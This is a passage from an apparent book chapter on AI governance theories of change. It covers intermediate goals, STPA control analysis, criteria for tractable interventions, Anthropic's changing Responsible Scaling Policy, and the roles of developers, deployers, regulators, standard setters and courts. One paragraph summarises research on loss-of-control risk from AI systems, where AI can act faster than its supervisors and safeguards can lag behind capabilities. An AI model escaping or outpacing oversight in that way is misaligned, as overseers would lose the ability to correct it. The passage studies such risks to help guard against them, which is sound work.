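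Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy, described a different gap in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021). He wrote that his team struggled to find good grants partly because it didn't know which *intermediate goals* to pursue, meaning nearer aims that would make a good outcome more likely. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced colleagues, but they agreed on very little and disagreed even about whether faster or slower AI progress would reduce existential risk.

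If people don't know whether a goal is good or bad, a plan can succeed at every political step and still make things worse. This is a more serious problem than a low probability of success, because a failed chain in the calculation above has no effect.

Muehlhauser advised people to build credibility and skills for a later "crunch time", when others might know better what to do. He guessed that crunch time, if it came this century, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. He also guessed that the important decision-makers would include security and technology officials in the United States and China, large technology companies and perhaps a few chip firms. He could thus identify likely actors before he knew what they should do. The case for waiting was stronger in 2021, before the period he named had begun.

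One attempt to fill the gap was a survey that Open Philanthropy commissioned from the think tank Rethink Priorities. In *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) report that in October and November 2022 they invited 229 people they considered knowledgeable about the subject, and 107 (47%) responded. Respondents described their preferred overall plan for managing advanced AI and how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals. They also estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive.

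The survey defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention, as with developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines in global health. In the seven-part chain, such a goal comes closest to the variable, so even complete agreement on the 53 goals would not identify the actor or the reason to act. MichaelA and MaxRa put the findings in a separate document, at first available only on request, with a policy on sharing them. Such a survey can show what a community favours, but support for funding a goal is only weak evidence that pursuing it would reduce risk.

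*Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) divides the field's research into three kinds. *Problem-clarifying* work examines the technology, who is likely to deploy it and the conditions for governing it. *Option-identifying* work maps the actors, the levers each has, and how others might influence the use of those levers. *Prescriptive* work sets priorities and drafts concrete proposals. Maas found more organised literature on the problem than on concrete proposals, but estimated that the review covered at best about 70% of the work on many of these questions.

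That imbalance partly supports the worry that AI governance describes more than it prescribes, at least as of 2023. But the division also shows that researchers had studied every part of the chain to some extent. The parts may be in different publications, by people who accept different diagnoses, so somebody has to check that they fit together. A good mechanism from one paper and a good instrument from another don't make a theory of change if the instrument acts on a different variable from the one in the mechanism.

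### Naming the controllers

Safety engineers can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find actors and decisions that an analyst might otherwise miss. STPA rests on an accident model developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson argued that explanations of accidents should go beyond blame and also cover social and organisational structures. The method treats safety as a control problem, in which somebody or something has to keep the whole system within safe limits.

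Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with air traffic. If every airline chose its own times and routes, they might all try to land at Heathrow at 5 pm. This would be dangerous even if no pilot made a mistake and no aircraft malfunctioned. Air traffic control prevents it by limiting what each airline may do. In terms of the two-developer game, the airlines are players and air traffic control is a rule-setter.

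An STPA analyst works in four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what controls each process, by which actions, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each control action, ask whether it would be dangerous to take it, to leave it out, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
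4. Explain why each of these *unsafe control actions* might happen, and change the design accordingly.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) breaks an unsafe control action into five parts: the controller, the control action, the type of failure, the context and the hazard. Uber's decision before the Tempe crash fits this format. Uber's management (controller) stopped providing (type of failure) a second operator (control action) while the cars still relied on people to prevent collisions (context), so a car could approach a pedestrian with nobody watching the road (hazard). This description is more useful than "competition eroded safety" because it identifies a decision that somebody could reverse.

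The method can also reveal that a controller is missing. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), if no existing controller can enforce a safety requirement, analysts can design a new one, and government regulation counts as a possible controller. Leveson and Thomas likewise include insurance, courts and organisational incentives among the means of control. *Safety III* (2026), a paper from the MIT group, gives some support for using the method beyond machines. It reports that many of aviation's most effective safety improvements were social and organisational.

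Researchers have recently started applying STPA to advanced AI, mostly to the problem of keeping control of particular systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) finds badly timed control actions especially worrying, because AI can act much faster than the people supervising it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a requirement that safeguards always match a deployed model's actual capabilities. If they fall behind, the system must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model. A company could adopt this rule now, because it controls both the safeguards and the deployment.

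Applying the method to a whole economy is much harder. The most ambitious attempt is *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System*, a self-published chapter that names no author. *About This Book* describes the book as "a personal research and documentation project". The chapter therefore has no institutional or scholarly standing, and its claims rest entirely on the reasoning it gives.

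Some of that reasoning is useful. The chapter lists fourteen kinds of controller, from legislatures to chip makers, and derives 22 remedies. It makes the complaint that regulators are slow more precise by pointing out that companies deploy new AI within months, while labour ministries take years to respond with retraining. That suggests a specific policy, such as unemployment insurance that rises automatically with an index of the tasks AI has taken over. The chapter also argues that no existing body can act on who captures the gains from AI across the economy, since tax authorities look separately at company profits, capital gains and payrolls. One remedy it proposes is a public dividend linked to AI productivity.

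But the chapter claims too much for its method. It says the system will respond as predicted if someone adopts a remedy, because the prediction is derived from structure and is "not a guess about behaviour". Voters, companies and governments choose how to respond to a new law, so any such prediction has to include guesses about behaviour. Leveson and Thomas advise engineers to draw a system's boundary around the parts that its designers can partly control. Nobody designs the world economy, and a controller drawn on a diagram has no authority until a government grants it.

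The chapter also describes a productivity dividend as "politically irreversible in practice" once households rely on it. If so, later legislatures would be afraid to repeal the dividend law, which would repair its broken link. This is plausible in a democracy where voters can still remove a government. But voters' influence also fades under gradual disempowerment, so the repair depends on the same influence the dividend was meant to protect. A careful STPA would list voters among the controllers and identify the conditions under which they could no longer remove a government.

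## What makes an intervention tractable

A plan can name every actor in the chain and still be a poor use of time, because extra work on it would change little. People who compare charitable causes would say the plan addresses a problem with low *tractability*. The term has an exact definition and, strictly speaking, applies to problems rather than plans.

### The formula

The definition comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky first developed the framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a quantitative version in late 2014. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours then presented it to a wider audience. It splits the good that an extra dollar does into three factors:

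- Scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- Neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying the three leaves good done per extra dollar, because the other terms cancel.

Suppose people spend $10 million a year on a problem, and doubling this would solve 5% of it. The tractability is 5% divided by 100%, or 0.05. An extra $100,000 is a 1% increase, so it solves about 0.05% of the problem. If people already spent $1 billion a year on an equally tractable problem, the same $100,000 would solve only about 0.0005% of it, because that problem is much less neglected.

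80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls tractability "solvability" and measures it by what doubling the effort on a problem would achieve. When the organisation adopted this definition, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) suggested that doubling effort might remove 10–100% of the damage from a problem where progress is easy, and 1% where it is slow. The measure treats a 10% chance of solving the whole problem as equal to certainly solving a tenth of it, so it does not rule out long shots.

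Structural risk does not fit this scheme well. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score higher than broad ones, so "combating malaria" scores higher than "global health". Similarly, "companies test self-driving cars with only one operator" will look more tractable than "competition erodes AI safety", partly because the narrower problem leaves out most of what makes the broader one hard. 80,000 Hours also finds solvability the hardest factor to score, because it requires anticipating the future. Where past interventions give no guide, as with gradual disempowerment, the scores are mostly judgement calls.

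### Tractable, feasible, effective, actionable, neglected

"Actionable", "feasible" and "effective" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A proposal to require two people in every self-driving test car is *actionable* if it says who should do what, for example that Arizona's legislature should pass such a law. It is *feasible* if the legislature could pass and enforce the law, and *effective* if a second person would prevent crashes. A worldwide halt to AI development might be effective but not feasible, and a company's ethics pledge may have the opposite problem.

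Even if the law is all three, that is little evidence that the competitive pressure on companies like Uber is tractable. Each way that companies cut corners might require a different law, or none.

A problem is *neglected* if few people work on it, which is sometimes a sign that it is hard to solve. 80,000 Hours estimates that almost two thirds of global ill health results from ageing in some way, but only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think this would be very hard.

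People usually call an *intervention* tractable in a looser sense, meaning that extra effort has a good chance of getting it adopted, enforced and kept. Six criteria help to judge this, but none measures how much the intervention would reduce the risk. That estimate still has to come from the theory of change.

### Someone who can decide

An intervention needs an identifiable decision-maker. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign users' access to two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It is clear who issued the order and who had to comply, whether or not the order was wise.

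Kulveit and colleagues suggest cultural norms that support human agency as one protection against gradual disempowerment. No single person or institution can adopt a norm for everyone else, so the suggestion would be easier to act on if it named an actor and a task, such as a public broadcaster and the programmes it should commission.

The decision-maker also needs *authority and capacity*. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* divides the ability to control a risk into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. Civil aviation does well on this criterion because technically competent organisations run highly standardised systems, which makes it easier to monitor them and spread the lessons of a failure.

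The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash, but it had no authority to make federal rules. Authority is not enough without capacity either, since the regulator in the two-developer game caught too few fast developers to deter them.

Comparing structural AI risk to aviation may make it look easier to manage than it is. Structural AI risk depends strongly on how people and institutions respond to the technology, and it comes from diffuse, weakly defined capabilities. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies have more trouble managing risks with either feature.

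### An action that survives competition

The action has to be *specific enough to check*. An inspector can count the people in a test car. It's much harder to check whether AI systems "remain understandable to humans", another aim in Kulveit and colleagues' list, because the aim leaves open which humans have to understand what, so a company could claim to comply whatever it built. Researchers might be able to turn the aim into a test, such as whether trained auditors can predict a system's decisions in a sample of cases. Without a test of this kind, the probability of catching an offender, *p* in the game, stays low however many inspectors a regulator hires.

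The action also has to *cost little enough that the actor will take it despite competition*. Transparency laws probably meet this criterion. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, describes the company's support for such laws in California, New York and Illinois. He wanted developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical safety incidents. Describing tests that a company already runs costs much less than delaying a product, and a law imposes a similar cost on the company's rivals.

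A company gives up far more by promising to stop development. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

A tractable intervention should also have *some benefit when others do not join*. Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), notes that acting alone against ozone depletion was worthwhile for some nations, including the United States. The Montreal Protocol eliminated most production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals, while the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases achieved only modest steps. Sunstein attributes the difference partly to the United States' judgement of its own interests and partly to the two agreements' different payoffs.

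Most countries that cut their greenhouse gas emissions alone would bear the full cost of the cuts and receive very little of the benefit. Sunstein argues that because these gases accumulate, even the United States and China would not reduce the problem much if they both stopped emitting entirely, though this probably understates what two such large emitters could achieve.

An AI developer that protects its models against theft protects its own property whatever its rivals do, much as the United States stood to gain from protecting the ozone layer even if other countries did not. A developer that slows down alone is closer to a small country cutting its greenhouse gas emissions, whose cuts have little effect unless other countries make them too.

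### Reversibility pulls two ways

The last criterion, *reversibility*, is harder to apply because it can count for or against a measure.

The argument for counting reversibility as part of tractability is that people can take more risks with measures they can undo. Suppose a measure has a 0.2 chance of producing a gain of 10. If failure brings a loss of 1, because the government can withdraw the measure quickly, the expected value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2. If the loss is 5, because companies and officials have reorganised themselves around the measure, the expected value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2. The measure is equally likely to work in both cases, but it is worth trying only if the loss from failure is below 2.5.

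Suppose a measure gains 10 units if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. It is worth trying if its chance of success is above 1/11, or about 9%. If failure would lose 5 units, the chance has to be above one third. Few proposals about structural AI risk have evidence good enough to support a claim that their chance of success is that high, so many more of them are worth trying if they are easy to reverse.

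This is close to the advice of David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology. In 1980 he described a dilemma in which people know too little about a new technology's harms to justify controlling it while control is still easy, and by the time they know enough, control is slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), note that he proposed several ways to cope with this, including keeping options open and preferring decisions with a low "control cost", the cost of fixing a mistake. If nobody knows this cost in advance, he recommends options with low fixed costs.

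A regulator that tries an incident-reporting form for a year meets the criterion, since it can drop the form having wasted only some paperwork. Large nuclear power programmes fail to meet it. Collingridge studied them, along with large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, and found that long lead times, large units and heavy capital spending made mistakes slow and expensive to correct.

The case against reversibility is that rivals may not trust a promise that is easy to undo. In the trust dilemma described earlier, where a lone fast developer gets only 2.5, being careful is the better choice if the probability that the rival will be careful is above two thirds. Suppose the rival has promised to be careful, but there is a 40% chance that it will drop the promise under pressure. With a 0.6 probability that the rival stays careful, being careful is worth 2.2 and going fast is worth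 2.3, so even a developer that would like to cooperate goes fast. If the chance of a broken promise is 20%, being careful is worth 2.6 and going fast 2.4. The same promise therefore changes the outcome only when it is hard to undo.

A law can also fail to deter developers if they expect it to be repealed. A regulator that catches three quarters of fast developers can deter them with a penalty of 2. But if both developers think there is a 40% chance that the legislature will repeal the law before anyone pays, the probability they assign to a penalty falls from 0.75 to 0.45, below the 0.5 needed, and both go fast.

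Writing from a developer's perspective, Amodei says that companies can change and adapt voluntary frameworks much more easily than legislation. He means this as a warning against legislating too early, but it is also a reason for rivals to trust legislation more. A company that is free to drop a requirement once it proves useless could also drop a useful one when a competitor pulls ahead.

Easy reversal is an advantage when a measure is mainly meant to produce information or to fix something inside one organisation. But it can defeat the purpose of a measure that works because others rely on it, such as a treaty or a promise to pause.

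Designers can sometimes get some of both by making mistakes easy to correct and pressure hard to give in to. They could set a fixed date for reviewing the evidence, give the decision to a body that gains nothing from relaxing the rule, or require notice before anyone withdraws. These safeguards increase the loss if the measure fails. Suppose that loss rises from 1 to 2 in the example above. The expected value falls from 1.2 to 0.4 if nothing else changes. But if rivals trust the measure more and its chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, which is higher than the original 1.2.

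A series of cheap trials also takes time, during which the technology may become harder to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the extreme version of Collingridge's dilemma is false, because industrial democracies have repeatedly let pollution grow and then brought it under control. But it counts this as success only if the environment can absorb the pollution without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. Kulveit and colleagues think that gradual disempowerment could be permanent. If they're right, regaining control later may not be possible, and easily reversible measures may be a poor response.

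### Do the criteria favour trivial measures?

The main objection to such criteria is that they select for small, measurable steps. Abolishing milestone bonuses at one company meets nearly all the criteria. A treaty to slow a race between states does badly on several, because it needs many decision-makers, may be hard to check, and may do little for a country if no other country keeps to it. Anyone who counted the criteria met would work on the bonuses, although the treaty might matter far more.

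Amodei's June 2026 essay gives the objection some support. He writes that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on transparency laws, chip export controls, and collecting data on AI's effects on jobs. These measures were meant to keep options open, prepare for a faster response later, or show the world what was coming. "These are not enough," he writes, "but they have felt like all that was possible."

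Amodei gives two reasons. Most policymakers judged AI by what it could do at the time, when it looked like a fairly ordinary consumer technology. And even if they had wanted to act, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules could easily have missed the most important ones. He says Anthropic repeatedly had this problem with its own voluntary policy. He thinks a rigid list of requirements would very likely leave out some of the biggest risks, while requirements that matter little took up 95% of the compliance effort. The figure looks illustrative, but the example shows how a requirement can be easy to check and nearly worthless.

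His account of what was politically possible deserves some scepticism, because he runs a company that stronger laws would have bound, and companies like his helped to determine what was possible. A more ambitious measure, California's SB 1047, was under discussion in 2024. It tried to address catastrophic risks, but some people who were worried about those risks had doubts about the bill, and he mentions his own "mixed feelings" about it.

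The three measures also differ too much to dismiss together. Export controls are easy to attribute and fairly specific, but they aren't small. Amodei considers them a major contributor to the US lead in AI. A bigger lead may not reduce structural risk, though, because in the racing models described earlier it can change what both the leader and the follower prefer to do.

Transparency laws were supposed to work indirectly, by producing evidence for better-targeted laws later. Amodei's account only weakly supports this reasonable theory. He says the risks became undeniable mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose capabilities revealed serious dangers to cybersecurity, and he doesn't credit disclosures under the new laws. Published test results may have helped people recognise the danger, but a company can publish those without a law.

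He now wants binding rules. Under Anthropic's proposal, qualified third parties would test models above a certain threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block models that posed unacceptable risks. The proposal does well on the first three criteria and would be much more than a small step, so the criteria don't always favour trivial measures. But it is aimed at dangerous models and would do much less about a state that gradually stops needing its citizens.

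### Ranking is not certifying

The best reply to the objection is that these criteria rank options but don't show whether the best one is enough. 80,000 Hours similarly says it uses its scores for relative comparisons rather than absolute estimates. An intervention can be the best one available and still solve only 1% of the problem. That shortfall is a reason to look for additional measures, but it doesn't by itself show that the intervention was the wrong choice.

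Society may need to invest more in a problem when it is less tractable. Wiblin's post *In some cases if a problem is harder humanity should invest more in it* (2017) gives the example of an optimist who thinks each extra person working on a risk would achieve ten times as much as a pessimist thinks they would. The pessimist would probably want humanity to invest about 10,000 times as much in total, because a harder problem keeps needing more people long after an easier one has enough. An individual may still reasonably choose the easier problem while governments spend far more on the harder one.

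This reply works only if the ranking includes the size of the effect. Suppose a disclosure rule has a 90% chance of success and would reduce a risk by 1%, while a treaty has a 5% chance and would reduce it by 40%. The expected reductions are 0.9% and 2%, so the treaty is better if the two take similar effort and would do similar harm if they failed. It remains better until its chance of success falls below 2.25%. The six criteria help to estimate the chances of success, but the objection is correct if someone ranks by them alone, because that ignores the size of the effects.

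When a proposal fails a criterion, the failure can also show how to improve it. A company that would lose too much by pausing alone may be able to accept a pause that applies only if its rivals pause too, or one that the law requires of them all.

### A checklist

An assessor first estimates how much the intervention would reduce the risk if it worked, then marks each criterion on the checklist as met, partly met or not met.

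| Criterion | Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Which person or body would decide? | The subject of the sentence is "society" or "we" |
| Authority and capacity | Could they order it, carry it out and enforce it? | They can only recommend it, or would rarely catch offenders |
| Checkable action | Could an outsider tell whether they had done it? | Any behaviour could count as compliance |
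| Bearable cost | Would they keep paying if a rival didn't? | It relies on one competitor's goodwill |
| Benefit alone | What does it achieve if nobody else joins? | Nothing happens until everyone agrees |
| Reversibility: mistakes | How quickly and cheaply could they undo it if it failed? | The costs are large and come before the evidence |
| Reversibility: pressure | If others must rely on it, what stops the actor from dropping it? | The actor can withdraw alone and without notice |

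## Who can act: developers, deployers, regulators, standard setters and courts

Someone has to identify who has the power to take a measure before asking whether it is cheap or reversible. Five kinds of actor make most of the relevant decisions about AI. Developers train the models, and deployers are the companies and public bodies that use them. Regulators, standard setters and courts make or apply the rules for both.

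### Developers

A developer decides what to train, when to stop, whether to release a model and on what terms others may use it. It can change these decisions faster than any legislature can act, and it knows more about its models than anyone outside. Developers have the most direct control over racing because it consists of these decisions. But a developer that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage, which limits what it can do. Anthropic's promise to pause is a well-documented attempt to accept that disadvantage in advance.

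Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It defined a series of AI Safety Levels with increasingly strict safeguards, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The company would pause training or delay release if it became able to build models faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. A footnote in the 2023 text added that dangerous models at other companies would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own to be dangerous.

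Anthropic later widened the exceptions in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, went further. In a footnote to version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. In that case it would also admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. The summary at the front still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate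 safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and moved the exception into the main text. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

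The company kept its safeguards against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. At higher capability levels, the old policy also required the company to protect its models from theft by hostile states. That requirement became a recommendation for the industry.

An appendix still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

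- *Anthropic is ahead.* It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then delays as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- *Everyone else is careful.* It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It then delays until its own precautions are at least as good.

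That leaves out a close race in which at least one rival is careless, where a promise to pause would require the greatest sacrifice. The second commitment is also harder to trigger than it looks. If Anthropic had four such rivals and were independently 90% sure of each, it would be only about 66% sure of all four (0.9⁴). To be 90% sure of all four, it would need to be more than 97% sure of each.

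In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reviews which parts of its theory of change worked. It credits the old policy with forcing the company to build better safeguards, which it activated in May 2025, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together. That part of the plan failed. In practice, the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before the trials finished.

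The old pledge may also have made honest measurement harder. Williams and Freund note that declaring that a threshold had been crossed would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it.

Whether Anthropic broke its word depends partly on the version of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post defending the change, an insider writes that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. A commenter replied that the policy was clearly presented as unconditional. The commenter is close to right about the 2023 text, whose only exception was for emergencies. The insider's defence is literally correct for versions from October 2024 onward, but it rests on a footnote, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting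 people who thought the pledge was binding.

Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators. This conclusion suits a company that wants to keep selling models, but the two-developer game also predicts it.

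In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. In these reports, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and acknowledge when it considers the absolute risk significant. Regulators and journalists can use this information, which is why Williams and Freund came to view the update more positively, although they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. A later revision partly addressed this objection. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 of April 2026 allows its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, to request external review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.1 had already made explicit that the company can pause whenever it sees fit.

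Rivals can't rely on a developer to pause, though, if it is free to do so but hasn't committed to it. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and under version 3.0 the company may publish a change on the day it takes effect.

Developers could agree by contract to delay products, but such an agreement among competitors may breach competition law even if its purpose is safety. An industry-wide pause therefore probably needs a government to order it or at least permit it.

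### Deployers

Deployers decide which human tasks to hand over to AI and how much human review to keep. These decisions drive labour displacement and much of gradual disempowerment. A private employer that keeps more staff than its rivals may lose business to them. A tax office or benefits agency has no competitors, so it has more room to keep people in charge, within the limits of its budget.

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum, M-25-21, on how federal agencies may use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" uses, where a system's output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, keep suitable human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, but an agency's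 chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

A companion memorandum on procurement, M-25-22, tells agencies to avoid dependence on a single vendor and to protect their right to move data and models elsewhere. An agency that can't leave its supplier will also find it hard to take back decisions it has delegated to the supplier's system.

A legislature can also limit deployers' choices. California's September 2026 law against firing decisions made solely by AI binds competing employers alike. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025, objecting that it required notice even for harmless tools.

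It addresses only part of the mechanism, because it governs who decides to dismiss a worker. A human manager can still decide to replace a whole department with software, or approve whatever the system recommends. Someone who has to sign off 240 recommendations in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, and the research that the NTSB cited after the Tempe crash gives little reason to expect people to stay alert in such a role. A deployer that wants real review has to give reviewers time, information and permission to disagree, and then check how often they disagree.

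No deployer sees the total effect of all deployers' choices. A hospital can decide how many of its own letters AI should write, but not how far the economy as a whole should depend on human work.

### Regulators

A regulator can impose the same burden on several competitors at once, which Anthropic couldn't do. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The act made Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and it went further than either by requiring an annual independent audit.

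The Illinois law places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which train the most computationally demanding models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* explains that the law applies even to companies that operate only partly in Illinois. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and update it every year. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must also cover risks from a developer's internal use of its own models, and developers must report critical safety incidents. The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing audit results.

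Illinois's frontier AI safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin only a year later, in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

California and New York already require developers to publish frameworks. Akerman, another law firm, points out that neither state yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow their frameworks. An annual audit should raise *p*, the probability of detection in the two-developer game, because an independent auditor checks even when nothing has gone wrong.

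But the developer still writes the framework, so in terms of the game, Illinois has improved the monitoring but left the players to decide what counts as fast. Akerman says auditors check whether a company follows its own protocols, while the state gains no power to say which models are acceptable. The firm loosely compares this to securities law, which makes companies disclose their condition and leaves investors to judge it. An audit could therefore catch a company that secretly broke a promise to pause, but it could not stop a company from openly removing the promise beforehand, as Anthropic did.

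The Act is still useful because it makes quiet backsliding on safety riskier for a company, and a later legislature could add minimum requirements to a working system of audits. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws together are a de facto national standard, since developers will offer the same models in those states as everywhere else. Levi and colleagues instead call the result an emerging patchwork. Federal politics could undo these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

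*Competition authorities* are the regulators with the clearest mandate over market concentration. They can investigate mergers and sue or fine companies that abuse a dominant position. But their powers often depend on legal categories that AI companies don't fit neatly, so one company can gain considerable power over another without a transaction that the authority can block. For example, in March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority closed its inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control of it, so there was no new merger to review.

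The US case against Google shows that authorities can also use antitrust law to influence AI markets. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in 2020 over Google's dominance in search. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine and its AI app, Gemini, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make it sell its browser, Chrome. The remedy could make it harder for Google to extend its dominance to AI, but it came five years after the lawsuit was filed.

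Reducing market concentration can also make it harder to stop developers from racing. If an authority keeps more companies in the market, more of them have to be careful at the same time. A single dominant developer would have less reason to rush, but far more power over its customers and the state. Regulators have to decide which risk is worse in a given market, and a competition authority's mandate usually covers only concentration.

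### Standard setters

Laws often state duties too broadly for anyone to test. The EU AI Act, for example, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. A standard can turn this duty into a procedure, such as inserting wrong recommendations into a reviewer's workload and counting how many the reviewer catches. Standard setters therefore affect how much human control remains in practice and how easily a regulator can detect when it is missing.

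*Harmonised standards* give private committees unusual influence over EU law. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard. A technical committee drafts it, and national standards bodies comment and vote. The Commission then checks the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities then presume that a system which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

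Using the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't use it has to show in some other way that it complies with the law, which is usually more expensive and less certain. The standard can therefore become the rule most companies follow, although no parliament voted on its details.

The Commission asked two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver standards for the AI Act by the end of April 2025, and they missed the date. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. Small groups would finish the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its first vote could be published without the usual second one. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, but most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. Late standards can weaken the Act, because companies have some grounds to object to a legal duty when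 nobody has settled how to test compliance with it.

Most members of JTC 21, the joint committee on AI, are experts nominated by national standards bodies. They need months to do the work and usually an employer willing to pay for that time, which favours large companies. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part through European associations, which have no vote. Corporate experts know things that outsiders don't, so excluding them would probably produce worse tests, but their employers have an interest in tests they already pass.

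Standards are poorly suited to problems that don't belong to a particular product. A standards committee can specify how accurate a hiring system must be, but it has no authority to decide how many employers should use the same one or how many jobs should remain. *The Digital Gorilla* cites critics who argue that the AI Act borrows heavily from product-safety law and imposes most of its duties when a system enters the market. The Act's separate rules on systemic risk, which cover the most capable general-purpose models, also bind the provider of each model.

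### Courts

Courts decide who pays for harm after it happens, and the prospect of paying can change behaviour beforehand. They can act on kinds of harm that no legislature foresaw, but they need a plaintiff with an injury and a defendant who caused it.

Structural harm fits the legal requirement of causation badly, almost by definition. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened *but for* the defendant's conduct. This is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test, so when a risk is structural in their sense, each developer can truthfully tell a court that the harm would have happened without its conduct.

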